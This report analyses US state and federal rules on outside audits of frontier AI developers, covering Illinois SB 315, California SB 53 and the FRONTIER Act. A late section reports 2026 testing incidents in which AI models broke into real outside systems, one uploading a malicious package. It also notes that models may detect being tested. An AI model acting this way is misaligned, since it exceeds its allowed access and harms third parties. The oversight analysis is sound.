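# Third-party evaluation and audit of AI developers in US state law

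## What an outside audit of an AI developer is, and where the law stands

A third-party audit of an AI developer is a structured examination of the company by someone who is neither the company nor one of its customers. The auditor compares what the developer has done with a set of stated requirements and reports the result in a written opinion. In 2026, the legislatures of Illinois, California and Virginia passed laws on the subject. Most of the interest is in the few companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

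Illinois is the only state that requires developers of this kind to hire an auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, so no developer has yet been audited under it. California and New York regulate the same companies similarly, but only require them to publish documents and report to the state. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the Illinois act as a move from self-reporting to independent verification.

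### Kinds of check

People use the word "audit" for several different activities, which a restaurant kitchen can illustrate. An evaluation tests the thing itself, as when someone checks a roast chicken with a thermometer. A compliance audit checks whether the cooks followed the kitchen's written hygiene plan, for example by comparing the temperature log with the plan. A risk assessment estimates how likely the diners are to fall ill, whatever the plan contains. Certification, such as a sticker in the window, is a statement that the kitchen meets a standard, and people who never see the kitchen can rely on it.

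The same kitchen can pass one of these checks and fail another. If the plan is poor, the cooks may follow it exactly, pass the compliance audit and still make people ill. A careful kitchen may fail that audit because nobody filled in the log.

Checks on an AI developer also differ by who does them. A developer that tests its own model before release is doing a first-party check. A bank that tests the model before buying access to it is doing a second-party check, because the bank is a prospective customer. A third-party check is done by someone who is neither the developer nor a customer.

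Evaluating an AI model means testing what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, describes third-party evaluation as independent experts testing a model's performance, safety characteristics and vulnerabilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models this way before release. Such testing produces findings about a model but does not establish whether the company followed its own safety rules, which a compliance audit examines.

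### Criteria, evidence and opinion

Every audit has criteria, evidence and an opinion. The criteria are the requirements the auditor measures the company against. The evidence is whatever the auditor examines, such as documents, records, interviews and test results. The opinion is the auditor's written conclusion on whether the evidence shows that the company meets the criteria. In an audit of company accounts, the criteria are the accounting rules, the evidence is the books, and the opinion is the signed statement that accompanies the annual report.

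In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to work much as accounting firms do, staking their reputation on what they sign. The coalition is an advocacy group that has advised legislators on these laws. Its comparison fits the form of an audit better than the content, because accountants have detailed common rules to measure against. For AI risk, the coalition itself names only one generally recognised framework, a voluntary one released in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

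The audit clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, provides for all three parts of an audit, which are criteria, evidence and an opinion. The criteria are the requirements of Section 10 of the act, which covers the developer's safety framework and public reports. Section 10 requires the developer to follow the framework as well as publish it, so the auditor measures the company partly against a document the company wrote. The auditor is entitled to all evidence reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor gives its opinion in a report, signed by the lead auditor, on whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report must also describe any material deviations and assess in detail the company's internal controls, meaning the procedures, sign-offs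 and records it uses to make sure its own rules are followed. DLA Piper points out that the act does not define internal controls.

This is a compliance audit that also looks closely at management. Section 10 does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is strict enough or whether a model is safe to release, so an auditor could truthfully report that a developer had complied with a weak framework. The act also does not require a developer to get a favourable opinion before releasing a model. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty, capped at $1 million the first time and $3 million for each later violation.

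### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois define their main terms in almost identical words. California's is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *S.8828* (2026).

All three start by defining a foundation model as one with broad training data, general-purpose output and a wide range of possible uses. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in total, including any later rounds of training that the developer applies to an existing model. Whoever trains such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers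 are subject to the heavier duties and the Illinois audit.

"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning in these laws. It is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

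- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The figure of 50 includes both the dead and the seriously injured, and is the same in all three states. The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

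These laws therefore do not cover much of what worries people about AI, such as a biased hiring tool, a chatbot that harms one user, or a long run of small frauds that never amounts to one large incident. European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, according to CSIS. A clean audit in Illinois will be an opinion on how a company manages a few kinds of disaster, not a general verdict on its products.

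### What the three frontier laws have in common

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law-firm summary, describes the three laws as sharing one core template. At its centre is the frontier AI framework, the document in which a large frontier developer sets out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover ten topics:

- how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice;
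- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the precautions it applies in light of those assessments;
- how it reviews assessments and precautions before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house;
- its use of third parties to assess risks and precautions;
- when and how it updates the framework;
- how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine a model's output) from theft or tampering;
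- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone;
- the internal governance that makes sure all this happens;
- risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight.

The state laws list the topics a framework must cover but let each developer decide the content, including where to set capability thresholds and which precautions to take. New York's wording is slightly more demanding because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic. In all three states, the developer must follow its framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

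The other main document is the transparency report, which every frontier developer, large or not, must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. Many developers already publish a "system card" or "model card" with each release, and the laws allow this in place of a separate report if it contains the same information.

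Third parties appear twice in the common template, once in the framework and once in the transparency report. Neither passage requires a developer to use them. CSIS reads the California and New York laws as making outside assessment optional and requiring only disclosure, and the texts support that reading. A company that used no outside evaluators would have to disclose that, but it would not be breaking any rule. Both legislatures considered a stronger requirement and dropped it before the final text.

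The three laws also require large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months by default. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They may black out parts of published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

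California's law has been in force since January 1, 2026, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. DLA Piper gives January 1, 2027 as the effective date for everything in the Illinois act except the audit, but the text of the act also delays the framework requirement until January 1, 2028. The delay may matter little, because a company covered by the Illinois act will usually have had to publish a framework in California already.

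### The position in December 2026

Four other measures on outside checks don't follow this common template. California passed two of them in September 2026. SB 813, whose final text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has the state's Government Operations Agency write rules for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are auditors the state recognises as having demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A Virginia law, included in the General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), has a legislative commission study whether the state should also have a framework for IVOs. The fourth measure is the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress for national rules, which LegiScan tracks in *US HB9925* (2026).

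| Measure | Outside check of the developer | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Disclosure only: the developer reports how far third-party evaluators took part | In force since January 1, 2026 | California Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Disclosure only, as in California | January 1, 2027 | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Required: an independent compliance audit every year | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if later | Illinois General Assembly |
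| California SB 813 | Recognised but voluntary: the state designates IVOs | Agency rules due by January 1, 2028 | GovBuddy |
| California AB 1405 | Recognised but voluntary: the state registers auditors | Registry due by January 1, 2029; registration compulsory for auditors from that day | CalMatters |
| Virginia study law | Under study | Commission's report due by November 1, 2026 | Virginia General Assembly |
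| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Proposed: annual audits, with federal licensing of IVOs | None; introduced July 23, 2026 | LegiScan |

SB 813 states that it does not intend to require companies to engage an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system in California. It does give them a modest reason to volunteer, because an audit done to a standard identified under the act is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. The act also requires the agency to publish a notice that its criteria are not a state endorsement of any AI system, so designating an auditor does not certify the models the auditor examines.

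AB 1405 likewise puts its duties on auditors. From 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct an audit of the kind it covers without registering. California has in effect regulated auditors without requiring developers to hire one. Illinois does require developers to hire an auditor, but it keeps no register of approved auditors. Its act requires only that the auditor be competent and have no financial interest in the developer.

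SB 813 defines an audit as a check on the controls a company needs to comply with state law. But it defines an IVO by its skill in assessing risk, and doesn't require an IVO to do compliance audits. California may therefore end up recognising risk assessors, whereas the Illinois duty is to hire a compliance auditor.

Virginia's study covers AI applications as well as frontier models, and the standards under study concern preventing personal injury and property damage in general. The Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in Virginia in early 2027, but the law requires the commission to examine licensing only if it first recommends a framework.

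The FRONTIER Act would go furthest. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of its sponsors, a federal under secretary would license and oversee IVOs, and each "very large" frontier developer would have a further verification duty. PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, an entry on a bill-tracking site, gives the threshold for very large firms as $5 billion in revenue, ten times the state threshold, and describes the audits as annual. The sponsors want uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), so the bill could displace many of those rules.

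The bill is still far from becoming law. House leaders referred it to two committees in July. By mid-September, none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and if the bill has not passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

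## Deciding whether developers' own safety reports are enough

California and New York rely on what large developers publish about themselves, while Illinois will also require an outside audit. The choice between these approaches depends on how far outsiders can trust a developer's own safety report. The usual argument for audits is that developers hold the relevant information and can gain by slanting it. One can favour audits for this reason without thinking that developers lie.

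### Why a published report needs checking

The developer of a frontier model knows more about the model's dangers than anyone else, which economists call an information asymmetry. Its staff see the test results, the safeguards that failed and the internal arguments over whether to release, while outsiders see only what the company publishes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an index that scored 14 major developers in 2024 on how much they made public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for the precautions against them and 15% for the effects of models once in use. California's disclosure law came into force later, so these scores mostly reflect voluntary disclosure.

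Developers also have reasons to play down risks, since a company that reports a serious danger may have to delay a release or pay for more safeguards. This pressure grows as models improve, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties nonprofit. Delaying a more capable model means losing more revenue, and its hazardous abilities are more embarrassing to disclose.

A developer can give a flattering picture without saying anything false, because it decides which tests to run, how thorough to make them and how to describe the results. Suppose two developers each report a "low" risk that their model would help someone make a biological weapon. One had specialists spend weeks trying to get dangerous help from its model, and the other gave its model a multiple-choice exam. The two summaries could read alike. The Center for Democracy & Technology makes the same complaint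 about one-word risk ratings, and adds that companies use different methods to assess the same risk. It also doubts that voluntary promises last, citing a journalist who says Google broke its 2023 promise to report on every significant new public model.

Readers can't tell how careful an unverified safety report is, so careful developers get little credit. Bommasani and colleagues expect verified disclosure to help with both problems. If outsiders confirmed what each company does, companies with weak safety practices would be easier to identify, and developers would have a reason to compete on safety. A company with verified good practices might also face less risk in court. These predictions are plausible, but nobody has yet tested them on frontier developers.

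Outside checks can also catch honest mistakes. When the research group Epoch AI independently tested OpenAI's o3-mini model on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, its results differed substantially from OpenAI's own. The Center for Democracy & Technology uses the case to argue that outsiders should not assume a developer's tests are rigorous, even if the developer ran them in good faith.

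All this supports having someone other than the developer check, but it doesn't settle what they should check. A compliance audit like Illinois's deals best with selective disclosure, because an auditor who reads the unredacted records can see whether the company skipped a step or left out a bad result. It is less useful for catching a flawed test that the company ran exactly as promised. Finding that flaw takes an evaluation or a risk assessment.

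### The California working group

The fullest official statement of this argument came from California. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier frontier AI bill, in September 2024, he asked three scholars to report on suitable guardrails: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. That December, their project, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024), set out a plan to collect comments on a draft and finish by the summer.

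The draft appeared on March 18, 2025 and received more than 60 submissions, with universities, industry and civil society each supplying at least a quarter. The final report followed on June 17, and the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) offered it as a framework for policymakers in other states too. The report took no position on any bill, but in September 2025 the state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53, now California's frontier law, as an attempt to carry out its recommendations.

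The June report gave more evidence than the March draft that the risks had grown. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic had put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The report also said more about the models that companies use in-house, incentives for auditors as well as developers, and the constitutional limits on forcing companies to speak. It suggested that states could borrow the technical expertise of federal AI bodies to run standardized risk evaluations. Pasadena Now's *Newsom's New AI Report Could Shape Legislation* (2025) noted that the emphasis on independent checks had changed little from the draft.

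The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that the draft report left out third-party risk assessments before release, and it asked the group to consider how to encourage developers to give qualified evaluators early access. The final report only partly addresses this request. It mainly recommends that developers disclose how much time and access an outside evaluator had before release, whether they paid the evaluator, and whether they restricted what it could say.

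Bommasani and colleagues call third-party risk assessment "essential", and give three reasons. Thousands of people outside the companies are willing to test models, far more than any developer employs. They come from more varied backgrounds, so they notice different problems. And they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. The practical proposals follow from this picture of a crowd of independent researchers:

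- legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith;
- agreed rules on how much notice to give a developer before publishing a flaw;
- a channel for passing findings to every company affected, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

The group did not recommend that a state require developers to hire an auditor, though press accounts made this unclear. LAist, for example, listed evaluation by "an independent, outside party" among the draft's suggestions to lawmakers. The report mentions certified auditors mostly in passing, as people who might receive information too sensitive to publish.

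Bommasani and colleagues count a contractor working for the developer as a second party, and they value third parties for having no such contract. Auditors under the Illinois law will have one, because developers retain them. The report is therefore good support for the law's premise that someone should verify developers' claims, but weaker support for its method.

### What the tobacco and oil companies knew

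Bommasani and colleagues base much of their case for verification on two industries that knew of a danger and publicly cast doubt on it. They say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

By the mid-1950s several published studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and one by the American Cancer Society had found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. The cigarette makers' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty and supported research bodies that called for more study. "Doubt is our product," one executive stated. The first compulsory warning, in 1966, was a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous", and the companies fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. Lawsuits eventually exposed the internal evidence. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and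 territorial attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

The oil companies' research concerned harm that had not happened yet. A 1968 report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that downplayed climate risks, six months after an engineer had warned its private task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

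In both cases, independent scientists had already published the right answer, but the public lacked proof that the companies agreed with them. An outside assessor with access to the companies' files could have supplied that proof decades before the courts did, and the companies would have found it much harder to call the science unsettled. Bommasani and colleagues go further and suggest that third-party assessment could have produced better climate policy. That is possible, but the tobacco companies drowned out good independent research for years, and they might have done the same to an assessor's report.

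The comparison with AI is loose in other ways. Statisticians could count deaths from cigarettes, but the catastrophic risks in the state laws are rare, severe events with little or no track record, so nobody can check a developer's estimate against a death rate. The oil case is closer because its evidence also came from models of the future. But climate modelling already gave usable answers, whereas Bommasani and colleagues describe current AI evaluation methods as "nascent and ad hoc". They also report that AI models can often detect when they are being tested, in which case a test may understate the danger.

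Unlike tobacco companies, which had evidence in their files that smoking was harmful, an AI developer may not know whether its models are dangerous. An auditor who reads all of the developer's files might find only that the developer is unsure too. That would still be worth knowing if the developer's published report had sounded confident.

Some commenters on the draft thought the comparison unfair. They said AI companies publish safety reports, invite outsiders to attack their models and write risk frameworks that no law required. Bommasani and colleagues replied that only time would show whether the companies live up to these declarations. A compliance audit compares a company's conduct with its declarations, so this disagreement is a reason to have one.

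Software is a closer precedent than cigarettes. In an analysis of SB 813, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) describes the flight-booking program that American Airlines extended to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that the program listed American's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president did not deny it and said this was why the system had been built. Anyone could confirm the fault with a timetable and a list of fares, but an auditor of catastrophic risk will seldom have anything as solid to check against.

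### Objections to outside checks

The lack of a measurable standard is a serious problem for auditors. Bommasani and colleagues cite building codes as regulation that works, and a California building inspector can check that a step is no more than 7.5 inches high. There is no equivalent figure for how well an AI model must resist requests for help with a weapon. Several commenters on the California draft raised the lack of evaluation standards and of a measurement science to support them.

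One reply is that standards come from practice. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) conceded that it was not obvious which standards would work, and proposed running trial versions of a testing regime to find out. Another reply is that a compliance audit requires less scientific knowledge, because an auditor can check whether a company ran its promised tests before release without knowing whether they were the best tests available.

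This second reply is sound, but the audit is only as useful as the commitments it checks, and vague commitments are easy to keep and hard to audit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria because new laws increasingly rely on these documents and it was unclear what they commit each company to do.

Legislators could write detailed standards themselves, but they might pick the wrong ones. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes what the company learned from its voluntary safety policy. He writes that with a fixed list of requirements, items that hardly matter may well take up 95% of the compliance effort while the list misses some of the biggest risks. A company can revise its own policy more easily than a legislature can revise a statute.

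Four business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, told legislators that the AI auditing ecosystem is "virtually non-existent". They said it lacks standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and the resources for audits this complex. An auditor who doesn't understand the technology has to accept what the company's engineers say, so the audit doesn't provide an independent check.

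Supporters reply that few firms will train auditors until someone has to hire them. Illinois allowed about 18 months between signing its law and the start of the first audit duty. A legislative proposal that Anthropic published alongside Amodei's essay would have government publish standards for evaluators, explore licensing them and fund new ones. The shortage also varies by field. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, acknowledges that outsiders may know more than the developer in some specialized or classified fields. It is still uncertain whether enough competent auditors will exist by 2028.

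An audit could also do harm if people thought it proved more than it did. Bommasani and colleagues warn that the public may read any testing before release as an assurance of safety. The Center for Democracy & Technology similarly worries about "transparency-washing", token disclosures that place no burden on a company and weaken the political will for something better. A developer that passes the Illinois audit could advertise itself as independently audited, and few customers would learn that the auditor didn't have to judge whether the developer's models were safe.

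Auditors can reduce false reassurance by stating plainly what they examined and what they did not, though this helps careful readers more than hurried ones. But developers' own safety reports already reassure people, often with claims that no outsider has checked. An audit makes the problem worse only if it raises readers' confidence by more than its findings justify.

The last objection is cost. The investor David Sacks mocked Amodei's proposals as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices known for long queues. Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of seat belts, which the US government required in new cars from 1968 over the car industry's opposition. By an official estimate, they have since saved more than 8,900 lives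 a year, and the requirement did not make American carmakers less competitive. However, an audit takes up skilled people's time every year, whereas a seat belt is a cheap part.

A better answer to the concern about cost is that the state laws spare small companies. Anthropic worried in 2024 that a demanding test would favour developers with more resources, but the Illinois audit applies only to large developers. Companies also already produce, for their own use, much of what an auditor would read. TechNet's complaint about duplication is harder to dismiss. The group points to separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut and fears that developers will face conflicting sets of best practices with no clear gain in safety. The California committee tried to address this by amending SB 813 so that an audit done for one set of rules could count towards similar ones. Nobody has yet paid for an audit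 under the Illinois act, so both sides are guessing what one would cost.

### Where developers and trade groups stand

Of the large developers, Anthropic has said the most about audits, and its position has changed. In its March 2024 post, it called its own safety testing "insufficient" because a single private company was making the decisions. It expected the law to eventually require some form of third-party testing before wide release, but wanted the mandatory tests to be few and narrow. A year later, Anthropic welcomed the California working group's draft and asked for "light-touch" transparency rules. It noted that no law then required frontier companies to have a safety policy or publish their tests, but it did not call for mandatory audits.

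By June 2026, Amodei was asking for much more. Disclosure had been the right policy, he argued, while the shape of the risks was uncertain, but now they were "clearly here". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how serious a threat frontier models pose to computer security. He wants a qualified third party to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers:

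- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of control over AI systems;
- automated research that speeds up the other three.

The government could then block or reverse a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. The tester could be a public agency or a private body that the government authorizes and inspects. Under Anthropic's accompanying proposal, the evaluator would also publish a review of the developer's risk report and say where it disagreed.

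Amodei describes a risk assessment backed by a government veto, which is far stronger than a compliance audit. He lists Illinois's SB 315 among the transparency laws Anthropic supported, so he apparently does not consider its audit the binding regulation he now wants.

Anthropic (2023) urged the federal government to mandate external red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses, as a condition of releasing advanced systems. The company treated compulsory outside testing as a matter for the future in 2024, left it out of its 2025 response and returned to it in 2026. Its position therefore did not simply shift from caution to compulsion, as the California committee presents it. Amodei's explanation is partly political. He says transparency rules had "felt like all that was possible". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in strict testing, which would bind it too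 but which a rich company can afford more easily than a new rival can.

According to the committee, OpenAI also publicly supported the Illinois bill. This suggests that OpenAI is willing to accept an annual compliance audit by a firm it hires, but it does not show that the company would accept a pre-release test that could lead to a government ban.

The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for several developers, is more guarded. It accepts that outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims, but recommends them "where appropriate". It considers them most valuable when a model is near a dangerous level of capability or relies on a new kind of safeguard. A developer that decides for itself when an assessment is appropriate can still avoid one that might embarrass it.

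The trade associations say they want auditors who are certified, follow common standards, protect confidential information and are held accountable for misconduct. These are reasonable conditions, and AB 1405 and SB 813 were attempts to meet them. The four business groups still opposed AB 1405. TechNet also opposed SB 813, and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it. The Chamber doubted that the seven-member commission in the bill's June version could master fields from healthcare to cybersecurity, and pointed to established standards bodies, which bring together thousands of experts over many years. Relying on those bodies might well produce better standards, but it would leave developers without a mandatory check for years.

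### The testing incidents of 2026

These arguments can be tested against four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July 30 and September 9, 2026, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

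Meta also confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026), and Google confirmed a similar case (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

Anthropic published an unflattering account and called its own models' behaviour misaligned, which counts against the tobacco comparison. But readers still have to take its word that there were only four incidents and that the models hid nothing. An outside reviewer with the test logs could have confirmed or corrected both claims.

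A reviewer might also have prevented some of the damage. A competent engineer can check whether a test environment can reach the internet by trying to connect from inside it. But the reviewer would have had to be there before the test began, and an auditor who comes once a year probably would not be. A compliance auditor would look instead for a rule requiring someone to confirm that each test is isolated, and for a record that someone had done so. If the company had never written such a rule, a narrow audit might have nothing to report. An examiner who worked for several developers could have been more useful by warning the others after the first accident, if its confidentiality terms allowed it.

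The models' recklessness would have been harder to foresee. It was discovered because the environment was real and the models kept going anyway. An outside evaluator might never have seen it in a properly sealed simulation, and could have caused the same accident if the simulation was badly sealed.

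## Setting the scope: who is examined, on what and how often

An outside examiner's findings depend first on what legislators tell it to examine. Legislators must also decide which companies to include and how often to examine them. Illinois and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, the bill now before Congress, made different choices on each point.

### Four things an outsider can examine

An outside examiner can assess whether a developer followed its own framework, how good its internal controls are, whether its risk management is adequate, or what the model can do. One examiner may do several of these at once, but each requires different evidence and can miss different problems.

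| What the outsider examines | What this can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the framework | Skipped tests, missed deadlines, unpublished changes | Weak thresholds, and risks that the framework leaves out |
| Internal controls | Rules that staff can bypass or that nobody is responsible for | Poor judgment by the people who sign off |
| Adequacy of risk management | Weak thresholds, neglected risks, precautions that are unlikely to work | Errors in records and test results that the assessor takes on trust |
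| The model itself | Dangerous abilities, safeguards that fail | Abilities the testers did not manage to draw out, other models, the way the company is run |

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes a compliance review from an adequacy review, which judges whether the framework and its implementation are enough to deal with the risk. As an example of a vague commitment, the paper cites a line in Anthropic's policy that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model. Anthropic would comply with that line whether or not it consulted anyone. A reviewer could check compliance if the policy stated when the company must consult.

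Reviewers also depend on what staff tell them. Drawing on research in fields such as accounting, Homewood and colleagues suggest that employees do better work when they expect an audit, and that some tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. Others stay silent because they fear retaliation or stand to gain from a release. These findings may not fully apply to AI developers.

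An assessment of internal controls examines whether the company's rules would be followed in future. Suppose a framework says that the company cannot release a model until the head of safety has signed a form. A compliance auditor collects last year's forms and finds every one signed. An auditor of controls also checks whether the release software would have stopped an engineer who had no form, and whether the head of safety could refuse to sign without losing the job. Neither audit shows whether the head of safety has good judgment. In amending SB 813, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentioned both the design of controls and their "operational effectiveness", since staff may ignore a well-designed control.

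An adequacy assessor has to form an independent view of the danger. This lets the assessor spot a threshold that is too high or a risk the company never considered, but it also leaves more room for dispute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, developers' frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power. Two competent assessors could read the same file and disagree about whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

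Developers that have volunteered for outside review have mostly chosen reviews of their compliance with their own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on their commitments to outside review. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, scored highest, at 90%, for promising annual compliance audits and seeking outside advice on its assessments. Anthropic got 75% for roughly annual reviews limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI got 50% because it promised outside checks of its security and safeguards but no compliance audit. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each got 10%.

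In April 2026, Anthropic authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its governing bodies, to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. These reviews can cover adequacy, but the trust does not have to request them.

How much any of these checks reveals also depends on how far the examiner takes the company's word. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four levels of assurance:

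- At the lowest level, a small team tests one system for a few weeks and accepts most of what the company tells it.
- At the next level, auditors work for months, repeat a sample of the company's own tests and compare decision records with what staff say happened. They can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but probably not a secret training run or a sustained cover-up.
- The two highest levels add monitoring over several years and aim to detect deliberate deception. In January 2026 the group thought neither was feasible yet.

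The Illinois act does not set a level. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues report that there are no generally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI that are detailed enough.

### What the Illinois auditor has to cover

The enrolled text of the Illinois act, the version that both chambers of the General Assembly passed, requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. Two summaries describe a broader audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026), from the law firm Skadden, describes an audit of compliance with "the Act's obligations", and the California committee described it in much the same way.

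Section 10 contains most of the act's safety duties, including the framework, the transparency reports, the regular summaries of risk from internal use, the limits on redaction and the ban on misleading statements. The auditor does not have to check compliance with the 72-hour deadline for reporting a critical safety incident (Section 15), the requirement that large developers file a disclosure statement with the state (Section 18) or the whistleblower protections (Section 20).

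The boundary is less clear in practice because Section 10 requires the framework to describe how the developer responds to critical safety incidents. If a developer commits in its framework to reporting incidents within 72 hours but takes two weeks, it has violated both the framework and Section 15, and the audit covers the delay. If the framework doesn't address timing, the auditor could leave the delay out.

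Section 17 adds to the uncertainty. It lets developers comply by following an equivalent federal law, but only if that law requires audits of incident reporting, among other things. Illinois legislators may have thought that their own audit covered incident reporting too. A developer can avoid this argument by asking its auditor to examine compliance with the whole act.

The ban on misleading statements extends the audit slightly beyond checking whether the developer followed its procedures. If a transparency report calls a model's biological risk low when the developer's own tests showed that it was high, the developer has probably violated Section 10, even if it followed every step of its framework. But the ban does not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, even if they were mistaken about the risk.

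The compliance audit in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, has a narrower scope. It covers internal controls and compliance with the developer's framework, but not the other duties in the same section. A federal auditor could therefore pass over a misleading transparency report that an Illinois auditor would have to mention. But the bill would have an under secretary of commerce set minimum requirements for frameworks, so developers would have less freedom to write weak ones.

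### How a weak framework can pass

Juniper, an invented developer, measures the risk of biological weapons by giving untrained volunteers a harmless laboratory exercise. Volunteers with only a search engine complete 20% of the steps. In its framework, Juniper promises special safeguards if volunteers using its model complete more than 90%. With the new model, they complete 60%. Juniper records the result, gets the required signature, publishes a summary and releases the model without the safeguards.

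A compliance auditor would find that Juniper had followed its framework, because the test took place on time, the score was below the threshold and the paperwork was complete. An adequacy assessor would notice the jump from 20% to 60% and ask why Juniper was waiting for 90%. If Juniper had no good answer, the assessor would find its precautions inadequate and recommend a lower threshold.

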